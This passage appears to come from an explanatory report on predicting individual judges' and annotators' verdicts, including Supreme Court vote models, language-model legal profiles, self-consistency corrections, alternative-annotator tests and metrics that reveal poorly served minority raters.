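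The middle justices can't explain all of the experts' errors, though. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) cites a figure from the project showing that the experts also got the outcome wrong in 34.7% of unanimous decisions. An expert who gets a unanimous decision wrong has probably misjudged the case as a whole, and the errors about individual justices are all in the same direction.

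The model made mistakes of this kind too. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* was about the technical question of whether a defendant could move a certain type of lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0. The model predicted a 5–4 reversal, so it was right about four votes and wrong about the outcome.

### Two centuries of decisions

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model that can handle changes in membership and tests it on about 28,000 outcomes and more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on different parts of the data. For each term, it was trained only on earlier terms. Its inputs include the parties,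 the legal issue, the lower court, and how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented.

The model predicted 71.9% of votes and 70.2% of outcomes correctly. Always guessing "reverse", which lawyers often call the safest bet, would have predicted about 63% of outcomes correctly in the 35 terms before the study, but only about 40% over the whole period, because the Court used to affirm much more often. Katz and colleagues therefore compared their model with a rule that guesses whichever answer was more common in the previous ten terms. That rule got 66.2% of votes and 67.5% of outcomes right.

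The model's lead was 5.7 percentage points on votes but only 2.7 on outcomes. The comparison somewhat favors the simple rule, because the researchers chose its ten-term window knowing that it worked nearly best for outcomes. But the model did worse relative to both simple rules under Chief Justice John Roberts, who joined the Court in 2005, so its average over two centuries is a poor guide to how well it predicts the current Court.

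### A language model on the 2024 Term

Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 Terms. For each case, the model receives information extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, including how often each justice questioned each side. It then gives the probability that a particular justice will vote to reverse.

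The test covered 56 cases and 501 votes from the 2024 Term. Stiglitz also re-ran the older models on that term, adjusting the 2002 model because the Court's membership had changed. The human crowd in the table comes from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people predict Supreme Court votes.

| Method, 2024 Term | Votes | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
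| Katz and colleagues' model | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| The 2002 model, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The crowd predicted votes better than Stiglitz's model by seven points, but the model predicted outcomes better by six. In 2002, too, humans did better on votes and a model did better on outcomes. The crowd had an advantage, however, because its members could read commentary and revise their predictions until shortly before the decision, while the model's predictions were final as soon as oral argument ended.

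The model's lead in predicting outcomes also rests on only 56 cases. It got 46 right, about three more than the crowd's percentage would imply and five more than always guessing "reverse". With so few cases, chance alone typically moves a score like this by about five percentage points. Stiglitz has been posting live predictions for the 2025 Term, which should be a cleaner test because nobody can know the decisions in advance.

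The version without oral argument beat the always-reverse rule by five points on votes but predicted 40 outcomes correctly, one fewer than the rule. It had learned something about individual justices that did not help it predict the Court's decisions.

### Why outcomes can be easier or harder to predict than votes

Stiglitz's model beat the rule of always guessing "reverse" by about nine points on both votes and outcomes. Both the model and the rule were eight points more accurate on outcomes. Outcomes are more one-sided than votes because a 6–3 reversal adds three votes to affirm but no decision to affirm. A forecaster who knows only which answer is more common will therefore usually do better on outcomes.

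Errors in predicting individual justices' votes can also cancel out when the votes are combined, as in the earlier calculation with nine contributors, provided the errors are independent and the vote isn't close. Stiglitz's results by vote margin show how irregular this cancellation is in practice.

| Actual vote | Cases | Votes predicted correctly | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
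| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% |

If errors were independent, 75% accuracy on votes would give about 95% accuracy on unanimous outcomes. The actual figure was 87%, and it may be too high, because Stiglitz lists five unanimous affirmances that the model got wrong, while 87% accuracy on 23 cases would mean only three errors. The 7–2 cases were harder to predict than the 5–4 ones, perhaps because many lopsided votes concern technical questions on which the justices have no firm views beforehand. The 6–3 cases were the easiest of these four groups to predict, since many split the Court along familiar ideological lines.

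Always guessing "reverse" would have matched the model's 75% accuracy on the eight 5–4 cases. The model predicted all six reversals correctly but missed both affirmances.

Outcome predictions also depend on how a method combines its probabilities for individual justices. Suppose five justices each have a 55% chance of voting to reverse and the other four each have a 5% chance. Counting each justice's most likely vote gives a 5–4 reversal. If the nine votes are independent, however, the chance of at least five votes to reverse is only about 9%, because nearly all of the five uncertain justices would have to vote to reverse. If those five always vote together, the chance is 55%, so the predicted outcome can depend on how closely the justices' votes are linked.

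Stiglitz deals with this by simulating each case 10,000 times. Every simulation draws a vote for each justice, with a shared random component that can push several justices in the same direction. He sets the strength of that component using cases outside the test term. The predicted probability of reversal is the share of simulations in which the Court reverses.

The model's accuracy ranged from 67% for Samuel Alito to 86% for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Sotomayor and Jackson are in the Court's liberal minority, so this result doesn't seem to fit Lowmanstone and colleagues' finding that people who disagree more with others tend to be harder to predict. Stiglitz suggests that many of the hard cases divide the conservative justices among themselves. The model also did fairly well on Roberts (77%) and Brett Kavanaugh (74%), who are often regarded as swing votes. With about 56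 votes per justice, though, most of the differences between justices could be due to chance.

### Predicting one justice from the other eight

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo predicted justices' votes with 83% accuracy without using any information about the law or the facts of the case. Their method predicts a justice's vote from the votes of the other eight justices in the same case and the Court's record in earlier cases.

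The method sorts justices into blocks that tend to vote alike and cases into blocks that tend to divide the Court in the same way. For one such sorting, the probability that a justice votes for the party appealing is

(l + 1) ÷ (r + 2)

where r is the number of votes that justices in the same block have cast in cases of the same block, and l is how many of those votes favoured the party appealing. If the block has cast 40 votes in such cases, 30 of them for that party, the probability is 31 ÷ 42, or 74%. Since nobody knows the right blocks, the method averages over many possible sortings and gives more weight to those that fit the voting record better.

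The researchers compared the block method with a simple rule, which predicts that the ninth justice will vote with the majority of the other eight and tosses a coin if they tie. The rule was right 71% of the time overall, but only 28% of the time in 5–4 cases. If the ninth justice is in the majority, the others are tied 4–4 and the coin is right half the time. The rule is always wrong about a justice in the minority, because the others split 5–3 the opposite way. It therefore gets an average of 2.5 of the nine votes right, or 28%. The block method predicted 77% of the votes in these cases correctly, because the Court's record shows which justices usually vote together.

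To check that these alliances explained the improvement, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes within each case, which kept every margin but broke any link between justices' votes. Both methods then scored 71%. Even with the real votes, neither method could identify the lone dissenter in an 8–1 case, since the other eight justices all voted the other way.

The data covered the first 150 suitable cases of each group of nine justices from 1953 onwards, ending with the group that sat from 1994 to 2004. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo left out cases in which a justice didn't take part or wrote a separate concurring opinion, so the sample is tidier than the Court's full caseload.

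They describe their method as more accurate than the experts and the model in the 2002 project, but those forecasters had to predict all nine votes before the Court heard the case. As Katz and colleagues point out, a method that needs some of the votes to predict the others can't forecast a decision in advance. Without any votes on a new case, it can't identify similar earlier cases. And once eight votes are known, the outcome is known too, unless those votes are tied 4–4.

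This kind of prediction could be more useful with lay contributors. If three of a forum's members have already judged a comment, their verdicts could help predict what the others would say. But a high score on such a test would show only that a method can fill gaps in cases people have partly judged, not that it can extend anyone's verdicts to comments nobody has judged.

### Profiles of a judge's legal philosophy

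A method for new cases can instead use a judge's past writing. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether a short profile of a judge's legal views helps language models predict that judge's position.

The profile covers fourteen questions, such as whether judges should follow the text of a law or its purpose, and whether they should defer to the government. A language model reads a justice's past opinions and decides which side each opinion favours on each question, or that it is hard to say. Averaging these answers gives the justice's profile. In the main test, the model receives the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, and predicts the justice's answer. The input leaves out the justice's name and whether the justice was in the majority.

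The test set has 110 cases decided under Chief Justice Roberts, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The researchers chose the five most recent opinions for the Court and the five most recent dissents by each of the 11 justices who had written the most opinions. The two opinions in a case always give opposite answers to the legal question. Without a profile, the model gets the same input for both, so it gets exactly one right and its overall accuracy is exactly 50%.

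The table shows the average for ten language models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Qwen.

| | Opinions for the Court | Dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.88% | 9.12% | 50% |
| With a profile | 82.94% | 40.55% | 61.74% |
| Change, in points | −7.94 | +31.42 | +11.74 |

The profiles contain some information about the justices. If they had only made the models less likely to choose the majority's answer, accuracy on dissents would have risen exactly as much as accuracy on the Court's opinions fell, and overall accuracy would still be 50%. The information is not just about politics, since a similar version of the profile still raised overall accuracy by about 10 points when the researchers removed the question closest to political ideology. Even so, accuracy on dissents remained below chance. Overall gains ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6-Luna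 to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Half of the opinions in this test are dissents, far more than their share of real votes. If the average changes applied to all votes, profiles would improve accuracy only where more than about 20% of votes are dissents. The vote margins that Stiglitz reports for the 2024 Term imply a share of about 17%. At that share, profiles would slightly lower the pooled score but greatly improve predictions for dissenters. This is only a rough estimate, because the test included no unanimous cases and scored only the justices who wrote the opinions.

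The models' training data probably also included many of these decisions. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court in 57% of cases, but the models matched it in 91% when given no information about the justice. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly reproducing memorised decisions. A model might also identify a well-known justice from the profile alone. An undecided case has no outcome to memorise, so a profile could have quite a different effect there.

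### A separate model for each judge

Zambrano (2025) asked in *The Judge Variable* whether knowing the judge helps predict rulings in French appeal cases about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but doesn't say how to weigh them, so judges have plenty of room to differ. The dataset has 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, one ruling per child. About 67% chose the mother's home, 22% the father's, and the rest a shared arrangement. To comply with French privacy law, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms.

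He trained "specialist" models on the past rulings of a single judge and a "generalist" model on the rulings of many judges. The best specialists reached an F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the generalist, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. The specialists did not transfer well to other judges, which suggests they had learned individual habits as well as general features of custody cases.

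The ten-point difference probably overstates the value of knowing the judge, since it compares the best of many specialist models with a single generalist. Some judges are also easier to predict because they nearly always rule the same way. A fairer comparison would test both models on the same judge's cases, along with a rule that always predicts that judge's most common ruling.

Better scoring also can't show what another judge would have decided on the same facts, because each French case in the data has only one ruling. If one judge chooses the father's home more often than another, the two may have different views or may have had different families before them. Zambrano would have liked to give several judges the same file, but found recruiting them impractical. On the Supreme Court, several justices consider the same facts in every case.

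### How far judges resemble other contributors

Like the contributors in annotation studies, Supreme Court justices disagree in patterns that past verdicts can reveal. The two settings are very different in some other ways.

The studies of judges had more data per person than the LeWiDi-2025 irony dataset. Stiglitz had about 9,000 votes from a small group of justices and records of their questions at oral argument, and Zheng and colleagues had long written opinions. Contributors to the irony dataset gave far fewer verdicts and no written reasons. A method that needs hundreds of votes or opinions from each person would be little use to a forum whose members have each judged twenty comments.

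Justices also influence one another, whereas annotators usually work alone. A justice inclined to affirm may switch after learning how a colleague intends to vote, for example to preserve a long-standing alliance. Alliances like those Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found could therefore reflect bargaining as well as shared values, and a model trained on the votes can't easily separate the two.

The Supreme Court's cases are also unusual, because it chooses most of them itself and tends to pick ones where it suspects the lower court made a mistake. As a result, it reverses more often than it affirms, and its cases leave out most of the easy questions that lower courts settle. A forum's data would have the same gap if people judged only its most disputed comments.

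Finally, "affirm" and "reverse" are weaker evidence of a person's values than "keep" and "remove". A justice who always sides with the government will vote to reverse when the government lost in the lower court and to affirm when it won. The 2002 project also counted a decision as a reversal if the Court reversed any part of the lower court's ruling. A model can predict these labels well without capturing what a justice thinks about the underlying question, which someone extending that justice's judgments to a new case would need to know.

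## How reliable one person's verdict is as a standard

If an annotator model predicts that Eve will vote to keep a comment and she votes to remove it, the model may be wrong about how she judges such comments. But Eve may also have misread the comment, or she might vote differently on it next week. Scoring against her verdict counts one error in each case, although only the first error comes from the model.

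Slips and wavering distort records of dissent the most. Suppose Eve's settled view differs from the majority's on 100 comments out of 1,000, and that on any comment she has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of her settled view. She will record a dissent on 90 of the 100 comments where she disagrees with the majority, and also on 90 of the 900 where she agrees. Half of her recorded dissents are then noise, and a model that predicted all her settled views correctly would be marked wrong on those 90.

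Asking her again separates real dissents from accidental ones fairly well, because she would repeat 90% of the real ones and only 10% of the accidental ones. If she repeats a dissent, the chance that it reflects her settled view rises from 50% to 90%. A person's *self-consistency*, the share of cases on which they give the same verdict when asked again, therefore indicates how far to trust their single answers.

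### Estimating stable verdicts from repeat answers

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to remove this noise from a dataset before scoring a classifier on it. Its standard is each person's *primary label*, the verdict the person would give most often if they judged the same case many times with no memory of earlier answers.

The method starts with the *flip rate*, p, the probability that a single answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them is a flip, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If d is the share of repeated answers that differ, solving for p gives

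p = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) ÷ 2

Hardly any dataset has enough repeats to do this for each person and case, so Gordon and colleagues pool similar cases. Their main example is the Jigsaw dataset, which has 1.8 million online comments that people rated as toxic or not, including 100,696 repeat ratings. They sort the comments into 20 groups by how the raters split. In the group that includes comments with a 6–4 vote for "toxic", people contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, which implies a flip rate of about 17.6%.

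The next step corrects the vote. If a share q of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the expected share of "toxic" ratings is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, because some of those people flip away and some of the others flip towards them. Rearranging gives

q = (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

For the 6–4 comment, q is about 65%. Random flips pull any vote towards an even split, so the correction makes the vote more lopsided. The software then draws ten simulated verdicts per comment from the corrected shares and scores the classifier's one decision against each.

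This procedure estimates how many people hold each stable view, but not who they are. Suppose a comment has one dissent in ten and the flip rate for similar comments is 10% or higher. The formula then estimates the number of stable dissenters at zero or less, so the method treats the comment as unanimous. If Eve was the dissenter and would have dissented every time, the correction removes a stable view. The flip rate on near-unanimous comments is probably lower than that, but a lone dissenter's view is still the most likely to be wrongly removed.

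Pooling raters can also understate the noise. If half the raters never flip and the other half toss a coin, the true average flip rate is 25%. On average, they contradict themselves on 25% of repeats, for which the formula gives a flip rate of 15%.

For datasets where nobody rated the same item twice, Gordon and colleagues fit a recommender model to everyone's ratings and use its error rate on those same ratings as the flip rate. This replaces evidence about a person with evidence about people who tend to rate like them. As the researchers acknowledge, the method treats a person's stable opinion as noise if nobody else shares it. On the two datasets where they could also use repeated ratings, the recommender gave higher flip rates than the repeats did, at 16.3% against 12.2% for toxicity and 22.6% against 5.4% for adult content.

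### Re-scoring a toxicity classifier

The paper's best-known result is that ROC AUC for toxicity falls from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

The two figures belong to different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against aggregate labels, while 0.73 is the adjusted score of a hypothetical "oracle" that always predicts the majority label and would score 1.0 against the usual standard. Gordon and colleagues also re-scored one real model, which is the fairer comparison, and its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Precision barely changed, from 0.527 to 0.514, but recall dropped from 0.827 to 0.499. That pattern makes sense if many individual "toxic" verdicts concern comments that most raters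 found acceptable.

The table shows how the oracle did on all five tasks, first against every recorded verdict and then against the estimated stable verdicts.

| Task | Measure | Recorded verdicts | Stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this comment toxic? | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Is this article credible? | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
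| Which meaning does this word have? | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What object is in this picture? | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Most of the disagreement about toxicity and adult content remains after the correction, so it seems to come from people who would give the same answers again. The correction is largest for credibility, at 13.5 points, but that dataset has only 50 articles and no repeat verdicts. The recommender approach overestimated flips elsewhere, so some of the 13.5 points may be real disagreement.

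Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the highest scores any classifier could reach. That is true for accuracy, because a single verdict on a case can't match more people's judgments than the majority verdict does, but it isn't true for the other measures. The real model's adjusted recall was 0.499, slightly above the oracle's 0.494, and a classifier can always raise recall by flagging more comments. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, and the oracle gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does. A classifier that ranked the first above the second could beat the oracle's ROC AUC of 0.734.

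Some people had rated the same comment three or more times, so the researchers could check the correction directly. They took each person's most common answer on a comment as that person's true primary label, which gave them 2,662 labels on 577 comments. Applying the correction to one answer per person moved the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to its score against those labels, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer, so most of the distortion remained.

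A primary label may also be the wrong standard for someone who can see a case both ways. A fact checker may change their answer because a different part of the article caught their attention, and might accept either label. The method still counts one label as right and the other as wrong. Recording that the person is split would be more informative in such cases.

### Dividing accuracy by self-consistency

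Another approach keeps the noisy verdicts and adjusts the score. *Normalized accuracy* is the share of a person's answers that a method predicts correctly, divided by that person's self-consistency.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the measure widely known. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

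The interview-based simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' original answers, and the participants themselves repeated 81.25% of them. Normalized accuracy, which measures the simulations' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency, was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for simulations that had only demographics. The interview-based simulations were still wrong about nearly a third of the answers.

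The ratio treats self-consistency as the best score a method could get, which it often isn't. Suppose each of a person's yes-or-no answers flips independently with probability 0.1. Two answers match if neither flips or both do:

self-consistency = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A method that always predicts the person's stable view is scored against one noisy answer at a time, so it matches 90% of the answers. Its normalized accuracy is 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.10, because it predicts the person's answers better than their own answers from another occasion do. A method with a ratio of exactly 1 would still be wrong about the stable view in one case out of ten.

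Under these assumptions, the correct denominator is one minus the flip rate. With s for self-consistency, the formula for p in the deconvolution turns this into

ceiling = (1 + √(2s − 1)) ÷ 2

which gives 0.90 when s is 0.82. But self-consistency is the right ceiling if people have firm views on most questions and toss a coin on the rest. Someone who tosses a coin on 36% of yes-or-no questions also repeats 82% of their answers, and no method can be expected to predict more than 82% of them.

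Real surveys presumably contain both kinds of inconsistency. With the participants' 81.25% consistency, the ceiling would be about 90% if flips were spread evenly over all questions and 81% if they all came from coin tosses. Normalized accuracy would then be between 0.77 and 0.85. If some participants really changed their minds during the two weeks, the ceiling is higher still, because a later change doesn't make someone's first answer harder to predict.

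### Newer results with repeat answers

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than the 2024 simulations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had since removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Still, the small difference suggests that the content of the interviews limits accuracy more than the model does.

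Adding each person's other survey answers helped. In a check on 200 participants, the combined simulations matched 73% of a person's answers, compared with 61% for simulations that had only demographics. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.)

For personality traits, the revision replaces the simple ratio with Spearman's correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. The square root appears for the same reason as in the ceiling formula, because the prediction is compared with one noisy measurement while a retest compares two. The combined simulations had a correlation of 0.86 with people's measured traits. Spearman's correction raises this to 0.88, whereas dividing by the retest correlation of 0.95 would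 have given 0.91.

Repeat answers also help interpret a poor result. In five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, the simulations' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average choice for every participant did about as well, with an error of 0.28. The participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21, so much of the simulations' error may be noise that no method could remove.

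### Comparing a model with a left-out contributor

Researchers who lack repeat verdicts from the same person can use other people's verdicts as the benchmark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a language model matches a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's members does.

Suppose the model's verdict is "remove" for the comment that Ana, Ben and Carla would remove and Dev and Eve would keep. The test first leaves Eve out. The model's verdict matches those of three of the remaining four people and Eve's matches one, so the model does better. When the test leaves Ana out, the others split 2–2. The model's verdict and Ana's each match two of theirs, and the tie counts in favour of both.

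Repeating this for every case gives two percentages for each contributor: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Because a model is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance from the person's percentage. Calderon and colleagues set this at 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for trained contributors and 20 for experts. The model beats a contributor if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's reduced one, after a correction for running several tests at once, and it passes if it beats at least half of the contributors. With enough cases, a model could therefore pass with 70% against experts' 85%, because the allowance lowers 85% to 65%.

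The comparison shows whether a low score reflects a bad model or a hard task. When crowd workers sorted word pairs into 16 kinds of relationship, two workers agreed only 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed even though it matched the majority on just 39% of the pairs. When three experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% but failed, which is weak evidence against the model because each expert had judged only about 82 comparisons.

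At least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets when the researchers allowed different styles of prompt. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The left-out person's slips lower their own score, so the human benchmark includes this noise. But the test doesn't distinguish Eve's slips from her stable dissents, and both lower her score. Calderon and colleagues prove that for questions with a fixed set of answers, the best possible model under their test always predicts the majority verdict. A model that perfectly reproduced Eve's settled views would do worse the more often she dissented.

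Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, confirm this in simulations of a related test, designed for data in which different people judged different cases. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. In simulations with two groups that held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test separately within each group if every group's view matters.

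They also advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

Both tests suit a forum that wants a substitute for a typical member. To find out whether a model can stand in for Eve in particular, the forum would have to compare the model's predictions with the answers Eve gives when asked the same questions again.

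### What a test has to collect

A test of individual predictions needs some repeat verdicts, preferably on a random sample of cases, because repeating only disputed cases would exaggerate how inconsistent people are. The gap between verdicts should be long enough for people to forget their first answers and short enough that few will have changed their minds. Park and colleagues used two weeks. On 108 of 131 shared questions, their participants were more consistent than respondents in the survey's own panels, who answered two years apart.

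Asking a person about each case more than once gives a better standard. With a flip rate of 10%, one answer matches the person's stable view 90% of the time, the majority of three answers 97%, and the majority of five 99%. To avoid asking everyone three times about every case, a forum could ask a third time only when someone's first two answers differ.

Estimating one person's self-consistency takes many repeated cases. If the true figure is 82%, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and 100 give about 7.5. Even the smaller margin is compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 6% to 15%. If 50 members each judged 100 comments once and 20 of those again, the forum would learn a fair amount about its members' average consistency but very little about Eve's. It would have to pool people or cases, with the risks already described for the deconvolution.

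The 5,000 first verdicts from those members also contain less information than 5,000 independent ones. Some members are harder to predict than others, and one misleading comment can cause errors for all 50. Suppose accuracy is 75% overall, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between members and 20 between comments. The margin of error is then about 5 points if we allow for clustering by member and by comment, compared with about 1.2 if we treat the verdicts as independent.

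A *bootstrap* can take this into account. The software draws 50 members at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the 100 comments. It recalculates the score from the matching verdicts, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Park and colleagues resample only members for most of their comparisons, which measures how much the result might change if other people answered the same questions, while Omar and colleagues resample cases, which measures how much it might change with new cases from the same pool of contributors. A forum that expects both new members and new comments needs to resample both, keeping each member's repeat answers to a comment together.

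## How aggregate scores hide minority judges, and measures that reveal them

A forum can measure its average accuracy precisely and still not notice that its method usually gets Eve's verdict wrong when she disagrees with everyone else. An evaluation can overlook people with minority views at three points. The forum may recruit too few of them, reduce the verdicts on each case to one label that leaves theirs out, or average their scores with everybody else's.

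No later calculation can make up for poor recruitment of judges. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a forum's members, and five random members judge each comment. About 77% of the comments will have no judge from the group, and only about one in a thousand will have the three needed to form a majority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that crowdsourcing projects often don't limit how much one person can label, so a few prolific workers may dominate the labels even when the pool is diverse.

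Readers often cannot check who is missing from a dataset's annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about their annotators' demographics, and only three report political leanings.

The survey also found 48 datasets that use a simple majority rule to produce a single label. This removes dissent and can make a method look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On average, alpha was 0.08 higher when the same model answers were compared with the coders' majority label than when they were compared with individual coders.

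*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and treats choosing annotators and merging their answers as separate problems. A forum could recruit a perfectly representative panel and still discard the minority's judgments by taking a majority vote.

Even if the forum keeps every verdict, reporting only average accuracy can hide how poorly a method does for a minority. Suppose 100 members each judge the same number of comments, and a method is 90% accurate for 95 of them and 40% accurate for the other five. Its average accuracy is 87.5%. If its accuracy for those five fell to 20%, the average would drop by only one point.

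### How far groups depart from majority labels

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represent the annotators who produced them. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts. For disgust in the GoEmotions comments, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In a dataset of judgments about whether texts were positive or negative, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement with the majority.

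These figures probably understate how isolated some people are, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. If three people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. Comparing each person with the majority of the *other* contributors avoids this bias.

The sentiment data also included demographics. White contributors had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black contributors (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation weren't significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26, so race is a weak predictor of how often the majority label matches a contributor's view. The reported test also implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of contributors listed. If some contributors were counted more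 than once, the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

DICES is a better dataset for comparing groups because all 123 contributors judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) took the majority verdict within each demographic group and trained a simple model to express it as rules. They compared those rules with those of a model trained on the overall majority. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

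For example, in one conversation a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature, then asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this change of subject unsafe, while older contributors were more likely to accept it.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding rules specific to underrepresented groups to the majority model, so that it flags anything that any group considers harmful. These rules can only push a verdict towards "unsafe", so the combined model would still flag content that a group accepts but the majority calls unsafe, such as the group's own slang. It also would not account for people who disagree with most of their own group.

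Sometimes the group that matters most is the one a comment attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts which groups a comment targets and then how raters from those groups would judge it. They used toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. The model's error in predicting the targeted group's combined rating was 22% lower than that of a model that used only the text. The test could include only comments that someone from the targeted group had happened to rate, so it still depended on which raters were recruited.

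### Counting dissents and false predictions of dissent

A forum without demographic data can still check how well a method predicts disagreement by using dissent recall, the fraction of dissenting verdicts the method predicts correctly. In the earlier example with five contributors, Method 1 missed all four of Eve's dissents. Method 2 predicted all four, but it also wrongly predicted ten dissents by the other contributors.

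A method can get perfect dissent recall without knowing anything about Eve. With two possible verdicts, it only has to predict the opposite of the majority verdict for everyone. The measure therefore needs a companion, the *false-dissent rate*:

false-dissent rate = false predictions of dissent ÷ all verdicts that agreed with the majority

Subtracting this rate from dissent recall gives the *lift*, which is how much more often a method predicts dissent when a person actually dissents.

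| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Always opposite the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent recall | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False-dissent rate | 0 of 46 | 10 of 46 | 46 of 46 |
| Lift | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Pooled accuracy | 92% | 80% | 8% |

Method 2 is the only one of the three that can predict when Eve will dissent, but only 4 of its 14 predictions of dissent were right. If a forum sent every predicted dissent to a human moderator, most would be false alarms.

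When there are three or more possible verdicts, a method can correctly predict that someone will depart from the majority but predict the wrong alternative. A full test then also has to check which verdict the method predicted, and the lift has to count every predicted departure, whether or not the predicted verdict was right.

### Lowest scores and gaps between groups

Dissent recall pools all the dissents, so a few frequent dissenters can dominate it. Scores for each person or group show who gets the poor predictions. The simplest summary is the lowest score, but chance affects it strongly. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 75% for each of 100 people, and each person has 20 held-out verdicts. Chance alone will typically bring the lowest score down to about 50%.

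The average for the lowest-scoring tenth is steadier, but the forum would still be selecting people partly for their bad luck. It could instead use half of the held-out cases to find the lowest-scoring people and the other half to measure how well the method predicts their judgments.

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is also useful, as long as the forum reports each group's score, because a gap can close when predictions get worse for the group that had been doing well. Jury learning narrowed the gap between Black and White contributors while reducing errors for both, which readers can see only from the separate scores.

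*PersEval* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports several of these scores together: a global F1 that pools all predictions, the average F1 across people, the average across texts, and scores by demographic trait. In one test, the language model Mixtral judged whether tweets were offensive. Adding five of each person's past verdicts to the prompt hardly changed the global F1 (0.538 to 0.531) but lowered the average across people from 0.495 to 0.398.

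Some of that fall may come from instability in the measure, because a person who called only one test tweet offensive gets an F1 of zero if the model misses it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of examples raised the per-person average from 0.515 to 0.535.

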